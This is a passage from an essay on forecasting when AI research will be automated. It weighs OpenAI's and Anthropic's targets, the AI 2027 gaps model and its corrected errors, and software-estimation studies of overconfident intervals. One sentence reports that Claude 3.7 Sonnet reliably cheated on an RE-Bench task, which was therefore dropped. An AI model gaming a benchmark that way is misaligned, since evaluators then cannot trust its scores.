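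The result is still evidence against automatically adding a delay to every lab target, because a project planned to take about eleven months finished on schedule, by OpenAI's account, despite a pause in training. It is only one case, however. OpenAI also both wrote the definition and judged the result, and a software team that chose its own acceptance test late in a project would usually meet its deadlines too.

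### The automated researcher due in March 2028

OpenAI's second target is much harder, and its scope has changed more. In October 2025 the company described a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects. In the interview about six months before the intern deadline, Pachocki described the "AI Researcher" as a group of agents that could tackle problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, economics and politics. The September 2026 report describes an automated researcher working "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the goal as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

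These versions could be met years apart. A system that proposes and tests small improvements under supervision might satisfy the September wording but fall well short of the original. Anyone who plans to judge the target in 2028 should write down now which version counts, how often the system must succeed, and who decides.

*A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, posted on the blog Second Thoughts soon after the announcement, argues that OpenAI's target date of March 2028 is far ahead of the trend. Its author, an experienced software engineer, thinks AI will not fully automate software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years. Large projects require skills that small ones don't, such as noticing that a whole category of faults has a common cause. When the post was written, AI systems could do two-hour tasks about half the time. Getting from two hours to 100 person-years takes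 about 16 doublings, which would take until early 2035 at seven months per doubling, or until the early 2030s at four. The post concludes that OpenAI can reach its goal on time only with a major breakthrough.

A reader with experience of language-model research replied that AI research is easier to automate than this suggests. The reader wrote that most research projects last three or four months, and that by 2028 AI might handle one that would occupy two or three people for three to six months. Such a project takes roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours of work, which is nine to eleven doublings from two hours. At four months per doubling, those doublings would take until late 2028 or the first half of 2029.

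Most of the gap between 2035 and 2028 therefore comes from the assumed project size and doubling time. Both calculations also started from a two-hour horizon, which was soon out of date, since METR measured nearly five hours in December 2025. The March 2028 target looks early on these assumptions, but under the reader's requirement it is early by months rather than seven years.

### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

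Anthropic made a bolder prediction in March 2025, when it told the White House science office in a set of recommendations that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In the essay the company cited, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also described them as working alone on tasks lasting days or weeks and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

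Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, proposes a test for Anthropic's prediction. For the prediction to come true, AI must at least be able to do all or virtually all AI research and development without human help, as fast as people could or faster. The prediction fails if AI clearly can't do that by the start of July 2027. The post puts the chance that the prediction comes true at about 6%.

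Redwood Research also found it unclear how confident Anthropic was. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but elsewhere the company's leaders used words like "could". Redwood settled on about 50% and noted that a well-calibrated forecaster will often be wrong at that level of confidence. A miss in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that Anthropic is generally too optimistic.

Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this had not happened, although the answer depends on which code one counts. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20 to 40% at a time when AI was probably writing most of the company's committed code.

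Anthropic had published no milestones for the period before powerful AI, so Redwood Research constructed some. For the prediction to be on course, AI would have to make research engineers about five times faster by September 2026 and usually complete engineering tasks that take people many months. By December, it would have to be able to automate almost all research engineering.

Anthropic's figures suggest that progress has been fast but well behind that path. The Rundown AI reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so even a share of 100% would not show that Claude can work without human help. These figures also rely partly on Claude's own ratings.

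By December 2026 the prediction had not come true, but about seven months remained until Redwood Research's deadline. The rise from under 1% to 26% had taken six months. For the prediction to come true, Claude would have to take over the rest of the work, including choosing which research to pursue, and do it all without supervision.

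## Looking for work missing from the list of steps

A forecaster who adds up the time needed for each step to automated research can estimate every listed step correctly and still predict too early a date, because the total leaves out any step missing from the list. Software estimators run the same risk when they split a project into parts. Experiments on whether splitting improves estimates have given mixed results, and the reasons are useful for judging AI forecasts built the same way.

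### Experiments on splitting an estimate

Listing the parts of a job tends to make people's estimates longer. Kruger and Evans (2004), in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, asked participants how long they would need for everyday jobs such as holiday shopping, formatting a document and preparing food. Participants who first listed the parts of the job gave longer estimates, and in the later experiments their estimates were also less biased. Listing made more difference for complicated jobs than for simple ones, presumably because a complicated job has more parts to forget.

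The results for programmers are less clear. In *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*, Connolly and Dean ran two experiments in which advanced programming students estimated how long they would take over whole projects and over the subtasks. Splitting the work improved accuracy in one experiment and made no difference in the other. The students also estimated how far off they might be, and were much too confident. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outermost 1% at either end of a student's range, where only about 2% should have. Splitting the task, training the students and changing the wording of the questions all failed to reduce this overconfidence.

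Splitting a project into parts can make the range of its estimate look narrower than it should. Suppose a project has ten equal parts, each uncertain by 30% in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by only about 9%. If they share a cause, such as an unfamiliar programming language, they don't cancel, and the total is still uncertain by 30%.

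*Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, by Jørgensen, has the most detailed evidence from working professionals. He paid a large IT consultancy for the time of seven teams, each with a project manager and one or two developers. The teams used written specifications to estimate the effort for two real projects, which had taken 1,340 and 766 hours. Each team estimated one project top-down, by considering it as a whole and looking for similar past projects, and the other bottom-up, by adding up estimates for the separate activities.

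Bottom-up estimates were more accurate. On the larger project they missed the actual hours by 23% on average, compared with 45% for top-down estimates. On the smaller one the errors were 31% and 55%. The teams did not gain this accuracy by becoming less optimistic, since both methods overestimated the hours on average, and on the smaller project the bottom-up estimates were lower, averaging 999 hours compared with 1,191 for the top-down ones. Both methods may have overestimated because the projects were smaller than the company's usual ones.

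Most of the top-down teams failed to find a useful comparison. Two of them remembered similar projects and how many hours those had taken, and both came within 12% of the actual effort. The other five missed by 67% on average. The company had a database of completed projects, but nobody found a match in it. An outside view of a single project therefore needs closely similar past projects.

Jørgensen also recorded the teams' discussions. Bottom-up teams spent 49% of their discussion on understanding the project, compared with 31% for top-down teams, which may be why the bottom-up teams did better. They spent another 16% on estimating the programming and only 7% on analysis, design, testing, management and documentation combined. Several teams calculated those activities as a proportion of the programming. Teams gave little basis even for their programming figures. One project leader suggested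 40 hours for eight user screens, then 112 after the developer objected, and the two settled on 100 without mentioning any earlier project.

The comparison favoured the bottom-up method in some ways. Teams had 90 minutes for it and 60 for the top-down method. All the participants had used the bottom-up method before, but most were new to the top-down one. An earlier study by Moløkken, which Jørgensen cites, had found that professionals who broke the work into parts were more optimistic than those who did not.

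These findings are compatible, because a list can make an estimate longer and still leave it too short. Suppose a developer guesses that a payroll system will take 60 days. Listing the parts reminds the developer of the printed reports and the login page, and the estimate rises to 80 days. The project then takes 110 days, because nobody thought to list the transfer of ten years of old records.

How much a list leaves out depends on where it came from. The consultancy's teams started from a standard breakdown that most of the company's projects used, so it already included the usual activities. Nobody has yet automated AI research, so forecasters have to base their lists on their own idea of what the work involves.

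### Integration and coordination

Some work doesn't belong to any single component. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a rule of thumb that a program takes at least three times as much effort when it has to work as a component of a larger system, because it must fit the other components and be tested with them. The factor of three comes from his experience and is not a measured average. By this rule, an estimator who lists every component but estimates each as a stand-alone program would miss at least two thirds of the effort.

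Brooks also planned for coding to take only a sixth of a project's schedule, with a third for planning and half for testing. On those proportions, a tool that wrote all the code instantly would shorten a 12-month project to ten months. A reader of Second Thoughts commented that AI wrote more than 90% of their code but the work went no faster, because writing code was a small part of it. Agents can now test and debug as well, so they might save more than a sixth of the schedule.

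Brooks's law says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, and the first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. With nine person-months of work and two months left, the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, which the plan didn't include, so only two people do the planned work. At the end of that month seven person-months remain, and five people have one month to do them. The plan also didn't include dividing the job again, among five people instead of three, which means redoing some finished work.

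Communication adds to the problem because a team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to coordinate. A team of 5 has 10 pairs, and a team of 50 has 1,225. The 6,000 agents of the 200-engineer lab described earlier would form about 18 million.

Only part of this applies to AI agents. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so nobody has to spend a month training each new one, and most agents would never need to contact each other. But two agents that change the same code still have to reconcile their changes, and an experiment that depends on another's result has to wait for it. Lifland and Jurkovic allow for this in a correction from December 2025, which treats one worker at ten times normal speed as equal to a hundred extra workers at normal speed. By that rule, a forecast that multiplies the number of agents by their speed gives speed too little weight relative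 to the number of agents.

### The AI 2027 model as a list of gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic call their decomposition the "benchmarks and gaps" model. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks such as writing scripts to train a model or making existing code run faster. A program scores each attempt. They left out two of the seven tasks, one because models could do well on it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

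The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI system in April 2025 scored about 0.6. The model starts from an average score of 1.5, which the forecasters call saturation and which is better than about 95% of human attempts. A curve fitted to past scores reached that score in 2026. The forecasters expected agents at that level to finish some tasks of several hours with little help, but to need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks.

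The model then lists six gaps between a system that saturates RE-Bench and a superhuman coder. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the estimate for a gap covers only the extra time needed after the previous gap has closed. The table gives medians in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with 80% ranges in brackets. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

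| Gap | What AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of about 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
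| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that must work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 agents per human engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Sum of medians | | 37 | 30 | 60 |

A further entry in the model allows for gaps that nobody listed. The time horizon figures depend mainly on the assumed doubling time.

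More than half of the 23-month difference between Lifland's and FutureSearch's estimates comes from feedback loops. FutureSearch noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. Much of the agents' success came from making small changes and keeping whatever raised the score, which they can't do without a score.

Lifland estimated the same gap by multiplying several guesses. Removing the automatic score might set progress back by 1 to 18 months, and that might be only 5 to 50% of the way to tasks whose results are very hard to judge. But an AI that could already complete huge coding projects would have covered 50 to 90% of that distance. Lifland used an AI model, o3-mini, to combine these ranges, and the result was 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic found that AI performance on messy tasks lagged behind performance on tidy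 ones by 15 months for tasks of under an hour and by 7 months for longer ones.

The cost and speed figure has a known error. In December 2025 the forecasters wrote that Lifland had mistakenly reasoned about speed and cost instead of speed and the number of copies. The corrected calculation gives about 9 months from one set of data and 22 from another, compared with his original median of 6.9 months.

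The forecasts include very little time for integration. All the forecasters gave parallel projects two months or less, about 4% of their totals. Brooks thought that fitting components together tripled the effort a program takes, but he was counting hours of work, while the forecasters were estimating how long AI developers will need to produce a system that can do that work. Their reason for the small figure was that an AI that can handle a huge codebase can also handle several connected ones. If so, integration could take up most of a project's hours and still need no extra months of AI progress.

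Work missing from a project plan always adds hours to the project, but an ability missing from a list of abilities delays the milestone only if it arrives after the listed ones. A critic who argues that the AI 2027 list is incomplete therefore has to name a missing ability and give a reason to expect it to arrive later than those on the list.

### Why the medians do not add up

The sums in the last row of the table are lower than the model's median time for closing all six gaps because the ranges are lopsided. For example, Lifland's median for feedback loops is 6 months, but the range extends about 5 months below that and 39 months above it, and the mean is about 21 months.

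As a smaller example, suppose two independent steps each take 2, 6 or 18 months with equal probability. Each has a median of 6, so the medians add up to 12. The nine equally likely totals are 4, 8, 8, 12, 20, 20, 24, 24 and 36, so the median total is 20. A step that goes well saves 4 months compared with its median, while one that goes badly takes 12 months longer, so a fast step makes up for only part of the delay from a slow one.

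The medians do add up if the steps always go well or badly together. The total is then 4, 12 or 36, with a median of 12. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps, which falls between these cases, because an obstacle to one ability would probably hold back the others. By a rough calculation, that makes the median for Lifland's six gaps about 45 months instead of 37.

These totals measure progress at the 2024 pace, not calendar time. The model assumes that AI speeds up its own development as the gaps close, so a month of progress at the 2024 pace takes less and less time. A programming error exaggerated this speedup. In one of the forecasters' examples, progress halfway through the gaps should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The forecasters estimate that the error moved the model's median by about nine months.

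With the original settings, the median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. In May 2025 Lifland kept the same list of gaps but revised several other assumptions, mainly about diminishing returns to research effort, and his median moved to March 2030. A reader who checks only whether the list is complete can therefore miss errors of a year or more in how the model turns the list into a date.

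### Whether a project is more than its tasks

Steve Newman objects that such lists treat a project as a collection of tasks. In the Second Thoughts post on OpenAI's 2028 target, he compares two projects he helped lead.

In 2005 Newman and two friends spent about four months, or one person-year, building the first version of what became Google Docs. He wrote the server, one friend built the toolbar, and the other made the web page that connected everything. Parts of the work were hard because several people had to be able to edit a document at once. But each of the three could keep the whole system in mind, and they dealt with problems as they arose or put them off.

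His later company, Scalyr, spent ten years and about 100 person-years on a system that searched huge quantities of computer logs across thousands of servers. Its engineers had to plan changes that would take years, and find and test the riskiest assumptions early. When the largest customer left, the company spent months working out what its real advantage was, then rebuilt the product around fast, cheap processing. Newman writes that the habits that had worked for the first project would often have hindered work at Scalyr.

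He also argues that what people learn from one task affects the others. An engineer who finishes one piece of a large program understands the whole a little better, and twenty small insights may together justify changing the design. If a company gives each piece to a separate agent and discards its memory afterwards, no agent accumulates those insights. Agents could keep written notes, but they would have to recognise which details will matter later.

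Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for shortening doubling times partly because the difference in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks may be smaller than between one-day and two-day tasks, at least for people. An AI that can plan a month's work, notice its mistakes and correct them might need little additional ability to handle a year's work. If so, later doublings would come quickly.

Newman's examples are two projects from one career, and they differ in more than size. The first was a prototype, while the second, Scalyr, was a business with customers to keep. Some of what made Scalyr difficult, such as deciding what to sell, is not software engineering. The examples make it plausible that large projects need additional skills, but they can't show how long AI will take to acquire them.

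The reader who replied that AI research is easier to automate than software engineering said that even major research projects at AI labs rarely last more than nine months. The reader added that the exceptions, such as GPT-4, take a little longer but divide easily into separate pieces. A project that three people finish in four months is the same size as the first version of Google Docs, and Newman himself says a project of that size needs little large-scale planning.

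But his post also quotes Nathan Lambert, who trains language models. Lambert says that around the launch of ChatGPT, the training that follows a model's initial training had two or three clearly separate stages. Now teams merge and split many versions of a model, and he spends much of his time predicting what will block the work. Both accounts can be right, because a lab runs many small experiments and then has to combine the successful ones in a few large models each year. An AI that can run the experiments may still be unable to combine their results.

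### What people still did in late 2026

By autumn 2026, agents were doing much of the coding at the leading labs, which showed what work remained for people. In September OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The AI 2027 list stops at the superhuman coder, so it includes almost none of this work. AI 2027 did expect the first superhuman coder to have at least average research taste for a frontier AI researcher. Anyone who treats the arrival of a superhuman coder as the automation of research is relying on that expectation.

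The coding itself was not fully automated either. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates for August to mid-October. Agents working without help succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. A plan that listed both kinds of task as "engineering" would hide that difference.

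According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's November report criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop", or low-quality output. They said that the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce important insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

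Judgment may lag because of how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training rewards those that succeed. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. It may take months to learn whether a choice of research direction was right, and even then people may disagree.

METR began to test this kind of work in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

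The models were improving at both checkable work and judgment. A year earlier, METR had rated their test designs "clearly below the bar", but it rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That bar is evidently lower than what METR would find useful. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so forecasters may have to estimate this gap without reliable trends to extrapolate.

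These results make Jurkovic's estimate of three months for feedback loops look too short. It took a year to get from "clearly below" to "borderline", and AI progress during much of that year was probably faster than in 2024. Lifland's and FutureSearch's ranges both allow for a gap that long. But the comparison is loose, because the AI 2027 milestone concerns coding from a vague description, which is easier to check than the design of a new test.

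Naam points out that evaluators prefer tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, so benchmarks contain too little of the messy work people do in their jobs. A forecaster's list of steps can leave out the same work, because a gap is easier to name and estimate if somebody has already measured it.

Agents also create work that was not on the original list. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results in October, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs had formal versions that a computer could check, but a proposed improvement to a training method has no such proof, so somebody has to repeat the experiment. The more improvements agents propose, the more experiments have to be repeated.

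Mowshowitz reports evidence on the other side from METR's study of Anthropic, which found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't tell how closely METR could examine research judgment.

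Research can also speed up a great deal while people still supply the judgment. Suppose choosing experiments and interpreting results takes a tenth of researchers' time. If agents did everything else instantly, and computing power were unlimited, the same researchers could do ten times as much work. A missing step of that size would hardly affect a forecast of faster research, but it would make a forecast of fully automated research wrong until AI could do that step.

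Some of the remaining steps may not depend on AI's ability. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude found and repaired the fault in a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude could probably have made that decision itself. A company may keep such decisions for people long after AI can make them, so they belong on the list for a forecast of when labs will stop relying on human researchers, but not for a forecast of when AI will be able to do the work.

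## Leaving room for problems nobody foresaw

A forecaster can allow for unforeseen problems by adding a margin, which moves the central date later, or by widening the prediction interval, which keeps the central date but covers outcomes further from it. Software managers often ask for both. When researchers compared the intervals with actual results, most were far too narrow.

### How often a "90%" interval contains the result

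If a developer gives 90% intervals for 100 tasks, the actual effort should fall inside about 90 of them. The hit rate is the share of intervals that contain the actual effort. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe?*, looked for hit rates in more than 100 projects at six organisations. About 30% of the projects had a minimum and maximum for each activity, but only three projects had logged the actual hours under the same headings, so the other teams could not easily check how good their intervals were.

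Developers on those three projects set limits that they thought the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside. It fell within them 33%, 44% and 21% of the time. Thirteen student teams gave explicit 90% intervals, and their average hit rate was 62%. Their course had warned them about overconfidence, and nobody expected them to be precise. On one of the industrial projects, the average interval was about a third as wide as the estimate. It would have had to be three times as wide as the estimate to include 90% of the results.

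In a second study, 20 professionals estimated a project that had taken their company about 2,400 hours. All 20 put the most likely effort below that, and only two of their 90% intervals included the actual figure. They then discussed the project in teams of four, and two of the five team intervals included it. The teams did better because their central estimates rose, not because they allowed for more uncertainty. One of the two successful teams had set its interval by taking its estimate plus or minus 50%.

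To find out why, Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 students to estimate the same programming task. The students were split into groups that gave intervals with 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% confidence. The median interval width was 80% of the estimate in the 50% group and 70% in each of the others. If the students had taken the probabilities into account, the 99% intervals would have been about four times as wide as the 50% ones. An interval's stated confidence level is therefore not very informative unless the forecaster has a track record to support it.

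Managers also reward narrow intervals. In the last study, 37 professionals compared two developers with the same central estimates and the same claimed confidence of 90%. One developer's narrow intervals contained three of the five actual results, and the other's wide intervals contained four. All but two of the professionals preferred the developer with the narrow intervals, although more of them thought the developer with the wide intervals understood the uncertainty better. One developer had told the researchers that a very wide interval would be "interpreted as a total lack of competence". AI forecasters may feel the same pressure, since a range as wide as 2027 to 2060 is less newsworthy.

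*The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* reports that intervals estimators call "90%" or "almost sure" typically contain the actual effort 60 to 70% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the estimate, these intervals need to be 1.6 to 2 times as wide to reach 90%.

### Whether feedback helps

According to Jørgensen and colleagues, weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people who bet on horse races are largely free of this overconfidence. These groups make many similar predictions and soon learn the results.

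Programmers seem to gain less from feedback. In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg had 13 professionals estimate ten tasks and told them the actual effort after each one. After the seventh task, the participants also counted how many of their intervals had contained the actual effort. Still, only 68% of their 90% intervals for the last five tasks contained it.

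In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen gave estimators even better conditions for learning. Five students and ten professionals estimated small programming tasks, wrote the programs themselves and saw the result as soon as they finished. Most were overconfident at first and stayed that way. Using an explicit rule to judge uncertainty, instead of going by feel, seemed necessary for improvement but did not guarantee it.

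Someone who forecasts the automation of AI research learns the outcome only once, perhaps years later, so experience alone is unlikely to have taught them how wide their prediction intervals should be.

It may help more for a manager to fix the interval at half to twice the estimate and ask how likely the result is to fall inside it, instead of asking for a 90% interval. Jørgensen and colleagues report that this change removed the overconfidence in one experiment. If an AI forecaster expects a milestone in 30 months, a reader can likewise ask how likely it is to take between 15 and 60 months.

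### Building an interval from past errors

Jørgensen recommends that estimators calculate the minimum and maximum effort from their own past errors rather than set them by judgment. This requires a list of finished projects with the original estimate and the actual effort for each. Here are ten invented projects, sorted by the ratio of actual to estimated effort.

| Project | Estimate (person-days) | Actual (person-days) | Actual / estimate |
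|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| B | 120 | 108 | 0.90 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| D | 200 | 210 | 1.05 |
| E | 80 | 88 | 1.10 |
| F | 60 | 72 | 1.20 |
| G | 100 | 130 | 1.30 |
| H | 40 | 60 | 1.50 |
| I | 150 | 270 | 1.80 |
| J | 70 | 182 | 2.60 |

The first step is to choose past projects for comparison, and Jørgensen and Sjøberg want ones whose estimates were about as uncertain as the new one. An estimate for a bank's system made from a vague one-page description belongs with other estimates made from vague descriptions, even if those were for hospital systems.

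The estimator then divides each project's actual effort by its estimate and sorts the ratios. (Jørgensen and Sjøberg use a slightly different measure of error, but it gives the same limits when read off a sorted list.) The middle of the list lies between 1.10 and 1.20, so the typical project took 15% more effort than estimated.

For an 80% interval, the estimator then uses the lowest and highest ratios among the ten past projects, 0.80 and 2.60, as the limits. If the new project is like the old ones, each of the eleven is equally likely to have the highest ratio, so the new one has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all the others and the same chance of falling below them all. That leaves a 9 in 11 chance, or 82%, that it falls between the limits. If the estimator dropped the two extremes and kept the middle eight, the new project would fall inside the narrower interval only 7 times in 11, or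 64%. A 90% interval set this way needs at least 19 past projects.

Finally, the estimator multiplies the team's estimate for the new project by the ratios. An estimate of 100 person-days gives a central figure of 115 and an 80% interval of 80 to 260. If the team has good reason to think it no longer underestimates, it can first divide all the ratios by 1.15, which gives an interval of about 70 to 226 around the original 100.

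Jørgensen and Sjøberg tested the method on the 13 professionals. Intervals calculated from each person's earlier errors had a hit rate of 82%, compared with 68% for the professionals' own intervals, but were more than twice as wide. The calculated intervals were still somewhat wider when the researchers narrowed them to a 68% hit rate, so the professionals did have some idea of which tasks were riskier. On a separate set of 145 tasks, calculated 90% intervals had a hit rate of 85%.

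The method works badly with few cases, and ten projects may not include any of the rare, very large overruns that give the record its heavy tail. For teams with no record of past projects, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory suggested an interval from half the estimate to double the estimate when the requirements are complete. The interval narrows to about 10% either way by the time the code is written.

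Nobody has ten finished forecasts of automated AI research to put in such a table. Forecasters can use the errors in their shorter-range predictions instead, but a prediction for next year may be much easier to get right than one for 2032. Until they have a better record, a sensible range for the time remaining runs at least from half their estimate to double it.

### The AI 2027 allowance for unlisted gaps

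Lifland and Jurkovic add a seventh line to the six named gaps in their model, "other task difficulty gaps", to account for unknown unknowns. The figures are in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Forecaster | Sum of medians for named gaps | Median for unlisted gaps | Share of named gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 37 | 5.5 (1–30) | 15% |
| Jurkovic | 30 | 3 (0.5–18) | 10% |
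| FutureSearch | 60 | 14.7 (2–58.8) | 25% |

*Timelines Forecast* gives no reasoning for Lifland's or Jurkovic's figure. The reasoning under FutureSearch's figure only repeats FutureSearch's text about feedback loops. These allowances are therefore judgments without stated support, and a reader who prefers another figure has no argument to rebut.

The median effort overrun in software is about 20%, which is slightly below FutureSearch's allowance and above the other two. But a software overrun covers every reason for a wrong estimate, including listed work that took longer than expected. The allowances cover only what is missing from the list, which is a reason for them to be smaller than 20%. However, most software teams have built something similar before, and nobody has yet built a superhuman coder, so more may be missing from the list. Software overruns are also measured in hours of work,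 and the allowances in months of AI progress. The comparison shows that the allowances are not absurd, but it can't show that 15% is better than 25%.

The median also hides how much time the line can add. The model treats Lifland's allowance as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The natural logarithms of 1 and 30 are 0 and 3.40. The midpoint is 1.70, which corresponds to the median of 5.5 months. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side, so the standard deviation is 1.70 / 1.28, or 1.33. The mean of a lognormal distribution is

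e^(1.70 + 1.33² / 2) ≈ 13 months.

The average allowance is therefore more than twice the median. The same assumptions give a 28% chance that the unlisted gaps take more than a year.

The named gaps are skewed too, and their means add up to roughly 120 months if the time horizon gap is also treated as lognormal. The allowance's mean is only about 11% of that total, well below the mean software overrun of 30 to 40%. Dividing the allowance's mean by Lifland's 37 months gives about 36%, but that figure isn't comparable to the mean overrun because the 37 months is a sum of medians.

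The correlation between the gaps, described earlier, also widens the total. Suppose there are seven gaps, each with a standard deviation of 4 months. If they are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 11 months. With the model's correlation of 0.7, it is about 24 months, because fast gaps offset slow ones less often. The formula for n equal gaps with standard deviation s and correlation r is

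s × √(n + n(n − 1)r).

The model's intervals are wider than the software developers'. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% interval under this model for the arrival of the superhuman coder ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Doubling an interval this wide would add little, and it matters more whether the median is in the right place.

### Errors in the model itself

The line for unlisted gaps covers abilities the forecasters did not think of, but not mistakes in the calculation, which turned out to be larger.

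In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timing model. The forecasters, who had offered to pay for corrections, gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. They answered the critique in detail in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025).

In one test, titotal ran the model backwards from 2025, which should have reproduced what was already known about earlier years. Instead it produced speedups below 1, as if AI had been slowing research down a few years earlier, which makes no sense for a measure that compares research with AI to research without it. The cause was the programming error described earlier, which had made the median of the time horizon model, the simpler of the two, about nine months too early. The forecasters wrote that they would have found the error if they had run this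 test before publishing.

The critique also attacked the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the following ones take 4.05, 3.65 and so on, and even an endless series of them takes only

4.5 / 0.10 = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds, which titotal took as a sign that the curve was wrong. The forecasters replied that a system with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. They also defended the infinite horizon, arguing that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no length at which it starts to fail.

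The forecasters' answer deals with the nanoseconds, but the result still depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling time is than the last, which nobody has measured. The original model treated this figure as certain to be 10%, and their next model used a median of 8%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that change alone moves the point at which the curve reaches infinity from 45 months to 56. Lifland later tried to estimate the figure from his own experience of coding projects, and got about 7% for the step from hours to weeks and 30% for the step from weeks to years.

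The two sides mostly agreed that many different curves fit the past data and give very different dates. They also mostly agreed that a graph on the AI 2027 website, which people had used to check new AI models against the forecast, did not come from the timing model and had its own programming error. But titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. The forecasters answered that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. In Lifland's example, someone deciding whether to start law school is relying on some view of AI timelines even if they never put a number on it.

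Lifland's May 2025 revision, made partly in response to Johnson, had already changed both models. The new treatment of diminishing returns alone made the time horizon model's median 13 months later and the gaps model's 8 months later. Together, the May changes moved the medians by 18 and 15 months:

| Lifland's median for a superhuman coder | April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon model | August 2027 | February 2029 |
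| Benchmarks and gaps model | December 2028 | March 2030 |

With the bug also corrected, the time horizon model's median was 27 months later than the original, in November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In the other model, Lifland's median allowance for unlisted gaps was 5.5 months.

In April 2025, the time horizon model put the milestone 28 months away. After all the corrections, the figure was 55 months, almost double. The May changes raised the gaps model's figure from 44 months to 59, an increase of about a third. Both results fall within NASA's rule of half to double, although the first only just does.

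Lifland's overall median of 2030 held up better than his models, which ended up close to that date once corrected. It was later than either model's original median, mostly because he thought factors outside the models were more likely to cause delay. This is only one case, and the overall figure was itself a judgment, but the case suggests that forecasters should add a margin for a model's errors outside the model, and that the margin should be years for a new, untested model. A model that outsiders have examined and its makers have corrected also deserves more weight.

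### Surprises that shorten the path

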